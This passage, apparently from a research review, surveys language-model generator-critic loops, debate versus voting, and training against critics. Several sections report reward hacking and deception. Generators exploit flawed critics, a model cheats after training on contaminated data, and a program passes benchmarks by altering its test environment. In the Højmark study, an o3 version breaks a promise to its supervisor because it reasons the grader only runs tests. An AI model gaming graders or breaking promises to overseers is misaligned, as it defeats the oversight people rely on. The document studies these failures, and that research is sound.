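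Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding errors was the main bottleneck. But even when told exactly where the error was, the model corrected fewer than half of the wrong answers, so its ability to fix errors was also a serious limit.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate a student's first mistake even when given the correct solution. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) found that stronger models raised fewer false alarms but also missed more errors.

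*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that models could detect some of their errors but often failed to correct them. On one multiple-choice test, models were 3 to 21 times as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one. Yet even when the researchers told them which answers were wrong, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only 17%. Claude 3.5 corrected 37%, barely more than the 33% expected from guessing among the remaining options. The below-chance results for Mistral and Llama suggest that they often kept their original answer or switched to another tempting wrong one.

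Self-Refine found that ChatGPT revised its answers better when feedback identified specific problems than when it was general. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a text, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with general feedback and 0 with none. The effect was much smaller when it had to make programs faster, where the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

### One generator with three critics

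Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had three critics review the same solutions from one generator. The generator, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted 100 olympiad math problems once each and got 52 right. Each critic saw the problem and the end of the solution, and either accepted the solution or rejected it with a written critique. After a rejection, the generator revised its solution once. Every problem had a numerical answer, so a program could grade the results.

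| | Same-model critic | Cross-family critic | Weakest critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Wrong answers flagged | 41 of 48 (85%) | 27 of 48 (56%) | 2 of 48 (4%) |
| Right answers rejected | 18 of 52 (35%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 0 of 52 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Right answers damaged | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |
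| Tokens per problem | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

The cross-family critic produced the only statistically significant gain (p = 0.0005). The same-model critic found more of the wrong answers, but its 6-point gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.146). The two critics' final accuracies did not differ significantly (p = 0.238). They differed much more clearly in how often they were right to reject an answer, which was 96% of the time for the cross-family critic and 69% for the same-model critic.

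The critic was the same model as the generator, but it had a clean context and saw none of the generator's work except the solution. It still rejected more than a third of the model's own correct answers, so its inaccuracy was not due to leniency toward its own work. In one case, it invented a geometric objection to the correct answer, 17, and the generator changed the answer to 7.

The damage was small only because the generator kept its answer after 15 of the 18 false rejections. The three answers it changed all became wrong. If all 18 had become wrong, accuracy would have fallen to 43%. A poor critic can therefore have a low damage rate, and the same critic could do much more harm with a generator that changes its answers more readily.

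The weakest critic could solve almost none of the problems itself. It accepted nearly every solution, often by restating it in polished language, and changed no final answers but doubled the number of tokens used.

These results come from one generator, one kind of problem and one round of revision. Tanveer gave the critics only the last 2,000 characters of each solution to stay within a provider's limits. A critic may have rejected some right answers because the supporting steps were cut off. The truncation applied to all three critics but may not have affected them equally.

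The provider's limits also cut off 16 of the cross-family critic's reviews, which Tanveer counted as acceptances. This probably lowered that critic's recall and may have made its false rejection rate look lower. But even if all 16 had been false rejections, it would have rejected 17 correct answers, still fewer than the same-model critic's 18.

The experiment cannot show that the critic's model family caused the difference in results. The cross-family critic may have been better at checking math. Its loop also used more tokens than the same-model loop even though it produced half as many revisions, so the critic probably reasoned for longer.

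### What happens after a correct criticism

Even when the critic correctly rejects an answer, the generator may keep it or replace it with another wrong one. In Tanveer's experiment, the generator kept 9 of the 41 wrong answers that the same-model critic flagged and replaced 23 with different wrong answers. With the cross-family critic, it kept 3 of 27 and replaced 12 with different wrong answers. When the generator changed its answer, the new one was right 26% of the time after the same-model critique and 50% after the cross-family critique, but the difference was not significant.

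Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found that between 53% and 94% of changed answers were wrong across 14 combinations of model, test and method. Some combinations used self-review and others used multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then revise their own. Nilayam and colleagues conclude that adding rounds or agents cannot raise expected accuracy unless a smaller share of the changed answers is wrong.

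A wrong revision lowers accuracy only if it replaces a right answer. Replacing one wrong answer with another wastes tokens but leaves accuracy the same. In Tanveer's experiment, half of the answers changed after cross-family critiques were still wrong, yet accuracy rose by 12 points because no right answer was lost.

Nilayam and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of changed answers had originally been right, but this is hard to reconcile with their other results. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 changed 126 answers during self-review, and about 43 of the new answers were right. If so few of the 126 had been right before, accuracy should have risen by about 7 points. It fell by 2, so GPT-4.1 probably replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than the paper reports.

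Whether a generator should follow criticism depends on how often the critic's objections are correct. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the planner-solver-reviewer pipeline made less use of good criticism than the group discussion did, but it was also better at keeping right answers that a critic wrongly rejected. It kept them 92% of the time, compared with 71% for the discussion.

A generator that tends not to revise after criticism is therefore useful with a critic like Tanveer's same-model one, which was wrong in almost a third of its rejections. The cross-family critic was wrong in only one rejection out of 28, so a generator that ignored it would mostly be ignoring correct criticism. A designer should measure the critic's precision before deciding how strongly to instruct the generator to follow its criticism.

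The gain also depends on how hard the problems are. Yang and colleagues compared two designs with a single agent. On the two easiest levels of problems, neither design improved on the single agent by more than about 2 points, but on most of the harder levels the designs gained 10 to 20 points. This fits the earlier formula for when a round helps.

### Several answers and a vote at the same cost

A loop should also beat other methods that use the same number of tokens. Tanveer's cross-family loop used about as many tokens per problem as five separate solutions. The generator could instead write five solutions and choose the most common answer, a method called self-consistency or majority voting. Tanveer did not test majority voting, so the 12-point gain does not show that critique was the best use of those tokens.

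Voting works when the right answer is the model's most likely answer, even if the model is usually wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. In a large enough sample, the right answer will almost always be the most common. If one of the wrong answers is more likely than the right one, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong. A good critic could help in that case.

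Most of the equal-compute experiments compare voting with multi-agent debate. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 answer grade-school math problems and revise their answers twice, producing nine answers per problem. Debate got 83.0% of the problems right, while voting over nine answers got 88.2%. Debate had looked better in earlier research partly because researchers compared it with a vote over just three answers, which scored 82.5%.

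*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) repeated the comparison with 23 small open-weight models. It also compared teams of three different models with votes by the same three models. *MADIAVE* (2025) found an advantage for debate when GPT-4o had to infer product attributes that the listing did not state directly.

| Experiment | Budget for each method | Debate | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
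| Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 9 answers | 83.0% | 88.2% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, copies of one model | 9 answers | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, three different models | 9 answers | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| *MADIAVE*, GPT-4o | 10 model calls | 87.9% | 86.7% |

In the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting to produce the same number of answers, because the agents had to reread one another's answers in every round. It also took 1.6 times as long. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) found that debate among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having each model revise alone, with equal or lower accuracy. In some settings, agents adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time.

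Some older comparisons may have been unfair to debate. Ferreira and colleagues discovered that long debates had silently exceeded the models' context limits. After they fixed this, debate tied with voting instead of trailing it by 1.8 points. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate did slightly better on average, and that losses on some problems canceled most of the gains on others.

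Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical explanation for why debate adds so little. In their model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and chooses answers in proportion to these weights. Let a be its weight for the right answer and S the sum of all its weights, so its chance of answering correctly is p = a/S. The agent then reads n answers and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. If each of the n answers is right with the same probability p, then

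```
expected new chance = (a + n × p) / (S + n) = p
```

Because a = S × p, the top line equals p × (S + n), and the chance stays the same on average. Individual agents may become more or less accurate, but debate does not tend to move them toward the right answer overall. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

The theorem assumes that agents count answers without judging the arguments for them. It therefore leaves out the ability that makes a critic useful, since an agent that recognized bad arguments and gave them less weight would improve on average. Choi and colleagues also improved debate by favoring answers that were more likely to be right.

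The experiments used five agents, and the vote counted only their five initial answers. Across seven tests with Qwen2.5-7B, voting averaged 76.9%, against 73.8% after two rounds of the main form of debate. The entire gap came from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six tests, the averages were nearly equal. With Llama 3.1 8B, voting stayed about 2.5 points ahead even without arithmetic, although it used fewer model calls.

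In debates run by Ferreira and colleagues, agents corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones. This looks better than the theory predicts, but it does not prove that the agents judged the arguments well. Agents that just switched to the majority answer could produce the same pattern, because the majority answer is often more accurate than the answers of individual agents.

These experiments are weaker evidence about loops with a dedicated critic, which reports faults instead of offering a competing answer. Most also used small or older models. Voting works only when a program can match the answers, as it can with numbers or multiple-choice options. Two good essays or software patches will rarely be identical, so a designer who generates several still needs a critic or an external check to choose among them.

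### How gains change from round to round

The first revision often brings most of the benefit, but the pattern depends on the task. Madaan and colleagues averaged the scores of three models over three rounds of Self-Refine:

| Task | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making programs faster | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
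| Writing with a list of required words | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

For programs, the first round produced about three quarters of the total gain. For the word lists, it produced just over half, perhaps because a text can leave out many words and a critic can keep finding the missing ones. The sentiment scores rose by about a point each round.

Gains ended sooner in debates about questions with a single right answer. Ferreira and colleagues tested ten mixed teams, whose accuracy was 84.6% before the agents read one another's answers and 87.2% after the first exchange. Accuracy then stayed flat through the fifth round, and fell on commonsense questions. In debates run by Nilayam and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gained 8.5 points on competition math over four exchanges, 6.7 of them in the first. In five of their eight debate settings, the final score was within 2 points of the starting score.

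Later rounds sometimes reduced accuracy. In the main debate format tested by Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 73.8% after two rounds, 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 69.3%, 67.9% and 67.6% after the same numbers of rounds. In the debates of Nilayam and colleagues, a much smaller Llama model fell from 42% to 33% on grade-school math, even though it had many wrong answers to correct. A low starting accuracy therefore does not help if the model cannot correct its errors.

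GPT-4's decline in Huang and colleagues' table is probably due to its high starting accuracy. Newer models may change fewer correct answers to wrong ones, but they also start with higher accuracy on tests like this one. When Nilayam and colleagues ran debates with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on grade-school math, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

More rounds can also improve one quality at the expense of another. When Madaan and colleagues asked models to invent acronyms, a revision could make an acronym easier to pronounce but less relevant. They therefore scored every version on several qualities and used the scores to choose one, instead of automatically keeping the last. This protects good early versions only if the scores are reliable, and in the essay experiment the judge's scores stayed high while human scores fell.

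Longer exchanges sometimes work better. *MADIAVE* compared ways to use ten calls to GPT-4o. Two agents with five rounds reached 87.9%, while larger groups with two rounds reached 85.2% to 86.8%. For questions with short answers, most of the other results support stopping after one or two revisions unless a test on similar work shows that further rounds help.

### What an external check adds

Madaan and colleagues found that Self-Refine improved math results by at most 0.2 points on its own, but by more than 5 when an outside source identified the wrong answers. Kamoi and colleagues found broad agreement that models revise well with dependable tools, such as a program that runs their code.

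More recently, Yang and colleagues tested the open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b on competition math problems. A single agent solved 57.4% on its first submission and 78.8% after an evaluator told it which answers had failed and it tried again. The pipeline with a planner and reviewer solved 72.8% on its first submission, so the planner and reviewer together added less than the evaluator's verdict did. Including retries, the single agent used about 48,000 tokens per problem and the pipeline about 400,000.

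Critics and retries also worked well together, since the pipeline and the group discussion both solved more problems than the single agent when all three could retry. But critics did not make the systems more likely to recover after a failed submission. On the second attempt, the single agent solved 37.0% of the problems it had failed, the discussion 37.2% and the pipeline 32.4%. These figures may understate how much critics help on a second attempt, because the problems that the discussion and the pipeline had failed were probably harder.

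The evaluator was also a language model, but it could compare each submission with a reference answer, the same advantage that answer keys gave in the early studies. Retrying would improve results even if the generator learned nothing from its failures, because each attempt is another chance to succeed. The result is a good guide for tasks with a reliable test or proof checker, but not for tasks where nobody can yet tell whether the answer is right.

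A check can also help by pointing to the fault. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes a test in which a model planted errors in answers, such as reversing a cause and its effect or leaving out a crucial fact. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 81.7% of the errors on its own and 90.9% after a short comment from a simulated user. The model that planted each error also wrote the comment, so the comment was based on exact information about the error, which real users often lack.

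## Training experiments that set a generator against a critic

A generator can be trained against a critic with reinforcement learning. The generator writes many answers, the critic gives each one a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the critic reliably accepts one kind of wrong answer, the generator learns to produce more of it. If the two models were only prompted, a mistake by the critic would spoil only the artifact being reviewed.

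Suppose 50% of a generator's answers are right, and the critic accepts 90% of them. Another 49% are plainly wrong, and the critic accepts 10% of those. The last 1% are wrong but contain a trick that makes the critic accept them every time. A simple form of training keeps the accepted answers and retrains the generator to produce them in the same proportions. Each round of training multiplies each kind of answer's share by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

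| Training passes | Answers that are right | Answers the critic accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 51% |
| 3 | 97% | 90% |
| 10 | 95% | 91% |
| 30 | 68% | 93% |
| 50 | 20% | 98% |

Without training, a trick that fools the critic would cause one false acceptance in every 100 answers. With enough training, the generator uses the trick in most of its answers, and the critic's scores keep rising as the work gets worse. A critic's average error rate therefore doesn't reliably show how well it will work as a source of reward, because the generator can learn to exploit even one small, consistent weakness.

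### What generators learn from a flawed critic

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a generator had to explain decisions by citing the features that determined them, and an exact checker could score every explanation. Training on the exact score for 150 steps raised it from 0.731 to 0.871. Training on a flawed critic's score instead lowered the exact score to 0.667, while the critic's score was 0.940. The generator had learned to cite too many features. One explanation from late in training listed eight when three were enough, so it was bound to include the ones that mattered.

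A more accurate critic gives the generator less to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two critics of medical and scientific answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of reference models on 76% to 82% of judgments, and gpt-oss-120b on 92%. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply, but the panel's scores rose much less and then leveled off. The generator exploited gpt-oss-120b less, although throughout training the panel still rejected some of the criteria that this critic newly counted as met.

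*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, distinguishes three outcomes: true quality may stall while the critic's score rises, it may fall, or, if the generator can modify the critic, early attempts to cheat may fail and stop, then return and succeed. Not every error in the critic does lasting harm. In one study in the review, leaky software tests raised the training score by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. Cheating can also spread between models. When researchers trained six models on another model's work, only 1.2% of which contained cheating, two began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

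According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the training record alone is not enough to determine whether the critic accepted wrong answers. The record contains the answers and the critic's verdicts, which would be the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. Someone has to check a sample of answers by other means.

During training on *Gaia2* (2026), a test of AI assistants, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its outputs, which overwhelmed the critic and led it to accept outputs it should have rejected. Once the researchers noticed this, they stopped it by adding a check of the output's style.

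### CriticGPT and planted bugs

Training a critic also requires a reward, and people may be unable to supply a good one. If raters cannot verify an obscure complaint about a program, they may reward critiques that only sound convincing. OpenAI addressed this problem in 2024 with CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*.

The contractors who planted bugs in ChatGPT's programs also described each bug. They were supposed to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of each program, with the known bug as a reference. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT was trained to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

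Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, though they typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. OpenAI estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to catch as many.

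CriticGPT's main weakness was that it found more real bugs only by making more claims, and more of those claims were false or trivial. OpenAI controlled this with a search that generated 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

```
reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticized
```

A larger bonus gave longer critiques, with more real bugs and more invented ones. OpenAI did not know which balance of the two would be best for training a generator. Without the search, CriticGPT was more precise but sometimes less comprehensive than ChatGPT. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones.

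CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem and a person then reviewed the answer, the person substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. A second contractor working without critiques did so in 6% of cases. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favor, because the 24% seems to cover only answers it had flagged.

OpenAI did not train a generator on the improved ratings. It assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but warned that critics might introduce consistent biases of their own. The programs were short, unlike the large projects that coding agents now work on.

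### A helpful and a deceptive generator

Another OpenAI project, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), trained both the generator and the critic. A single generator wrote solutions to grade-school math problems in two roles. It had to convince a much smaller critic with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the deceptive role.

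Let V′ be the critic's score for a solution minus its average score for the other solutions in the batch. A solution fits the role if it is correct and the role is helpful, or wrong and the role is deceptive. The most successful version of the reward was

```
+V′   if V′ > 0 and the solution fits the role
−V′   if V′ > 0 and it does not
−1    otherwise
```

After each round of training, the deceptive solutions became examples for the next critic, which learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones. An answer key determined which solutions were correct, so a persuasive but wrong solution still counted as wrong.

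The smaller critics became harder to fool. A critic whose initial training had used a thousandth as much computation as the generator's remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round after the initial one. A critic trained with a hundredth as much withstood every attack after the initial round, within a limit of 8,000 training steps. But a critic as large as the generator did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a deceptive generator can more easily predict the mistakes of a critic that resembles it, which would be a drawback of using the same model for both roles. They also acknowledge that poorly chosen training settings could explain the result.

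A separate experiment removed the roles and rewarded the generator only for the critic's score. Training continued until the generator's accuracy fell below 20%. Adding the generator's wrong solutions to the next critic's training data generally delayed this collapse but did not always prevent it.

Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether people could check the solutions in 45 seconds. When they trained the generator only to reach the right answer, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. The helpful generator's accuracy improved less, but its solutions stayed as easy to check as before training. Training a generator to be clear to a critic may therefore help human reviewers too. Deceptive solutions became harder for people to detect over the rounds, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

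### A critic for proofs, and a critic for the critic

The game depends on an answer key, which a proof does not have. A proof can reach a true conclusion through a false step, so checking it requires reading the argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to check proofs this way, then used it to train a generator.

1. Train the critic. Mathematicians graded proofs written by a model as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor gaps and 0 for a serious error. The critic read each problem and proof, listed any faults and gave a score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' grade.
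2. Check the alleged faults. The critic could earn the full reward by giving the right score and inventing the reasons. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second critic to judge whether the alleged faults existed and justified the score. They multiplied the first critic's reward by this judgment.
3. Train the generator. The critic's score became the reward for each new proof.
4. Reward honest self-assessment. The generator also had to grade its own proof, and part of its reward depended on the accuracy of that grade.
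5. Update the critic. Better generators made subtler errors, so the critic needed harder examples.

The second step raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate. But the second critic also measured that quality, so the improvement may partly reflect the first critic learning to write critiques that the second critic rates highly.

The fourth step was a response to the generator's overconfidence. When the generator had to write a proof and grade it in one answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when the trained critic easily found flaws. This resembles the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured when models rated work placed in their own turn. The result does not show that the work's position caused the leniency, because the critic, besides being separate, had been trained to grade proofs.

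Shao and colleagues changed the incentive. Let s be the critic's score for the proof, s′ the generator's own score and m the quality of its written self-assessment. If the answer is in the required format, then

```
reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m
```

With a perfect written assessment (m = 1), the formula gives these rewards:

| Critic's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
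| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator gets a higher reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it, but always gets a higher reward for a correct proof than for an admitted failure. The reward therefore doesn't encourage it to write bad proofs and report them as bad. The weakness is that honesty is measured by agreement with the critic, so if the critic wrongly accepts a proof, the generator gets the full reward for making the same mistake.

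For the fifth step, the system wrote several critiques of each new proof and had the second critic check every alleged fault. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed critiques supported, or full marks if no critique found a real fault. Unclear cases went to experts or were dropped from the data. In the last two cycles, this process replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

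They then tested repeated refinement on 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The generator wrote a proof, graded it and revised it until it gave the proof full marks or reached a limit on attempts. Average scores rose substantially as the limit increased from one attempt to eight. When the generator chose its best proof from 32 separate series of attempts, the chosen proofs scored well above the average, so its self-assessments helped it identify better proofs.

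But the project's own critic supplied these scores, and the generator had been trained to score well with earlier versions of that critic. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested 20 leading models as graders and found that they still fell short of the level of agreement among experts. The refinement results are therefore weaker evidence than the competition results, which mathematicians graded.

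The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, where the best human score was 90. The same model wrote and reviewed the proofs, so a model can be a very useful critic of its own work after this kind of training.

These results required far more computation than an ordinary loop. The system started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 critiques of each proof. In every round it chose the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight critiques, and wrote a revision for each pair. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 critiques or after 16 rounds. Each round produced 512 new proofs, so a full search produced more than 8,000. Shao and colleagues did not compare this with writing the same number of independent proofs and choosing the best, so it is unclear how much revision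 helped.

### Training both models together

If the critic stays fixed during training, the generator can learn to avoid the faults that the critic tests for. *RLAC* measured this effect in a programming experiment. Over three rounds of training, the share of a frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%. When the critic was trained alongside the generator, the share stayed above 39%.

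The frozen critic can still appear to work if the generator scores well on accuracy partly by saying less. In an experiment with short biographies, factual accuracy was 82.5% with the frozen critic, slightly higher than the 81.7% with a critic that kept learning. But the biographies contained an average of 17.8 correct facts with the frozen critic, compared with 21.6 with the learning critic and 19.6 before training.

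The outside validator keeps the critic from becoming too harsh or too lenient, because the critic earns a reward only for finding a real fault. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, accuracy fell slightly below the untrained model's.

The gains also appeared on separate programming tests, where the average score rose from 50.8 to 53.2 for one model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another. The learning critic had a small advantage over a frozen one. On one benchmark, the score was 93.3% with the learning critic and 92.1% with the frozen critic, or about two problems out of 164. For biographies, the same fact checker supplied both the training signal and the final score, so those results are less independent.

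*$V_1$* (2026) uses known test results to train a generator and a critic together. The generator earns a reward when its program passes every test. The critic scores the program from 0 to 1 and earns a reward only if its score is within 0.2 of the correct one, so a critic that always answers 0.5 earns nothing. Joint training could still go wrong when the critic trained on pairs of wrong programs. The generator could start submitting empty programs, which the critic earned easy rewards for rejecting. With safeguards against this, the generator wrote better programs than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, even when it had only one attempt.

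For essays and research reports, no test can settle whether a criticism is right. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) instead had a judge model read the request, draft, critique and revision. The critic earned a high reward if it had identified a real weakness, the generator had followed its advice and that part of the text had improved. A critic would therefore lose reward if it was so harsh that it invented weaknesses or so lenient that the text didn't improve. They then trained the generator to prefer successful revisions to its original drafts.

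Kim and colleagues found that larger critics wrote critiques that looked better but helped a given generator little more than those from smaller critics. Larger generators, however, gained much more than smaller ones from the same critique. This supports training a critic for the generator it will work with. Their 8-billion-parameter critic led to better revisions than a 120-billion-parameter critic without this training. Training both the generator and the critic raised the generator's score on a writing benchmark from 72.33 to 76.72. But language models supplied the reward and graded the benchmark, so the generator may have learned to write what such models score highly.

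Joint training can also fail when the generator becomes too good for the critic to judge. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a critic to tell a model's answers from an expert's. If the generator matched the expert perfectly, the critic could only guess, as in generative adversarial networks, and its random verdicts would disrupt training. The method therefore shows the critic both answers side by side and allows it to call them a tie.

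### Generators that learn what the grader wants

Beyond a few tricks, training may teach a generator to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even when its users or developers want something else. Such a model is hard to recognize because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behavior.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two motives by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones; in the other's, these preferences were reversed. If each copy's style matched the preference its documents gave the grader, the model was sensitive to that preference and not just to the style.

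They first tried this on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests it rated the user-pleasing model as slightly more loyal to the grader. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning and without safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, later versions favored the grader more. The trend was clear on some tests and weak or uncertain on others.

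In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In one case, a late version of the model recalled that OpenAI's leadership would treat a broken promise as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would only run tests, so it made a promise and broke it.

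Højmark and colleagues also tested models that others had trained to cheat on programming tests. In a version of gpt-oss-120b trained this way, the model's belief about the grader shifted the style of its code by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the version trained to cheat. Cheating and attention to the grader therefore seem to be linked, though the strength of the link depends on the model.

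The grader here is any automated process that scores a model's work, so these results apply only indirectly to critics that write comments. The results also come from unfinished models. Even so, they suggest that giving the critic a clean context has limits. A generator that has learned what critics reward keeps that knowledge in its weights, so it can still influence a critic that starts in a new session.

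### Automatically built critics

Large-scale training needs a critic for every task, but most tasks lack one. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents write programs to judge other agents' work. The agents writing the programs saw the task and its starting files, but no correct solution and none of the other agents' attempts.

The programs were usually too strict. On Terminal-Bench, those from the Veritas system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Giving the system more information sometimes made this worse. On a customer-service benchmark, its agreement with the official verdicts was 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the rules that told it to judge outcomes and make each check as loose as possible, it wrote more checks and rejected more correct work, and agreement fell to 0.25.

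Some coding agents failed to deliver a working program. One agent's programs gave the best verdicts when they ran, but they gave no verdict on 67 of the 189 Terminal-Bench attempts, so the agent's overall score was close to chance.

The benchmarks' official checks more often accept wrong work. Zhang and colleagues cite an audit of 500 programming tasks that experts had already screened, which found that 26 still had tests that passed wrong solutions. In another case, a program scored 100% on three benchmarks without solving any task, because it could alter the environment in which the tests ran.

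For training, a critic that is too strict is probably safer than one that is too lenient, but it can leave the generator with little to learn from. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a reward based only on the final outcome gave no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps, and the true score drifted down slightly, to 0.714. Strict checks can also teach the generator the wrong lesson if they reject correct work for arbitrary details, such as the exact wording of an error message. Zhang and colleagues have not yet trained a generator on the programs from Veritas, so it is unknown whether closer agreement with official verdicts would produce a better generator.

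## Reports from coding and mathematics systems in use

Developers have reported how their generator and critic loops perform on real work. Their tasks are longer than those in most experiments, and some of the results are impressive. But most of these developers evaluated their own products, and they usually added the critic along with better planning, tools and instructions. Few ran the same system without its critic, and none published a controlled test of clean context. Their reports are therefore better evidence of what a whole system can do than of how much each part contributes.

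### Anthropic's application builder

In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a system in which three Claude agents build a complete application from a request of one to four sentences. A planner expands the request into a specification, a generator writes the program one feature at a time, and a critic tests each feature. Before coding a feature, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it. The critic can object, and the two exchange files until they agree on what counts as finished. For the level editor of a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria.

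The critic clicks through the running program in a browser, as a user would, and also checks the server and the database. If any of its scores falls below a fixed threshold, the feature fails and the generator receives a list of faults. The critic works outside the generator's conversation, but besides the artifact it has the specification and the agreed criteria, and it can observe what the program does.

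The engineer gave the same one-sentence request for a game maker to this system and to a single agent, both running on Claude Opus 4.5. The full system cost more than 20 times as much. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games were unplayable because the characters did not respond to any input. The full system produced a playable game, although one character sank into a platform and a wall was too high to jump over.

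The comparison covers one run of each design, and the designs differed in more than the critic. The planner had turned the sentence into 16 features, so the full system was also trying to build a more ambitious program. Anthropic does not report a run with the planner but no critic, or one in which the single agent could spend 20 times as much.

The critic also needed a lot of tuning. In early runs, it found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtle bugs. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grading seemed reasonable. Even then, the critic missed bugs in parts of the program that it had not explored thoroughly.

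Separating the critic from the generator therefore did not make the critic strict. Anthropic argues only that making a separate critic skeptical is much easier than making a generator critical of its own work. That is plausible, but the report gives no measurements of either. The tuning also matched the critic to one person's judgment, and that person then judged the results.

Anthropic first tried the loop on web page design, where no test can settle whether a page is good. The critic scored each page for design quality, originality, craft and usability over 5 to 15 rounds, and a full run could take four hours. Scores generally rose and then leveled off, but the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. The generator tended to attempt more complicated designs as it responded to criticism. In one run, it spent nine rounds on a polished but conventional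 page for a Dutch art museum, then discarded it and built a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through.

Such jumps are a good reason to save every version. Even before the critic had given any feedback, the first versions were better than pages made without the criteria. The generator's instructions included the criteria, so writing them down accounted for some of the improvement. Huang and colleagues found the same thing when they added a missing requirement to Self-Refine's first prompt.

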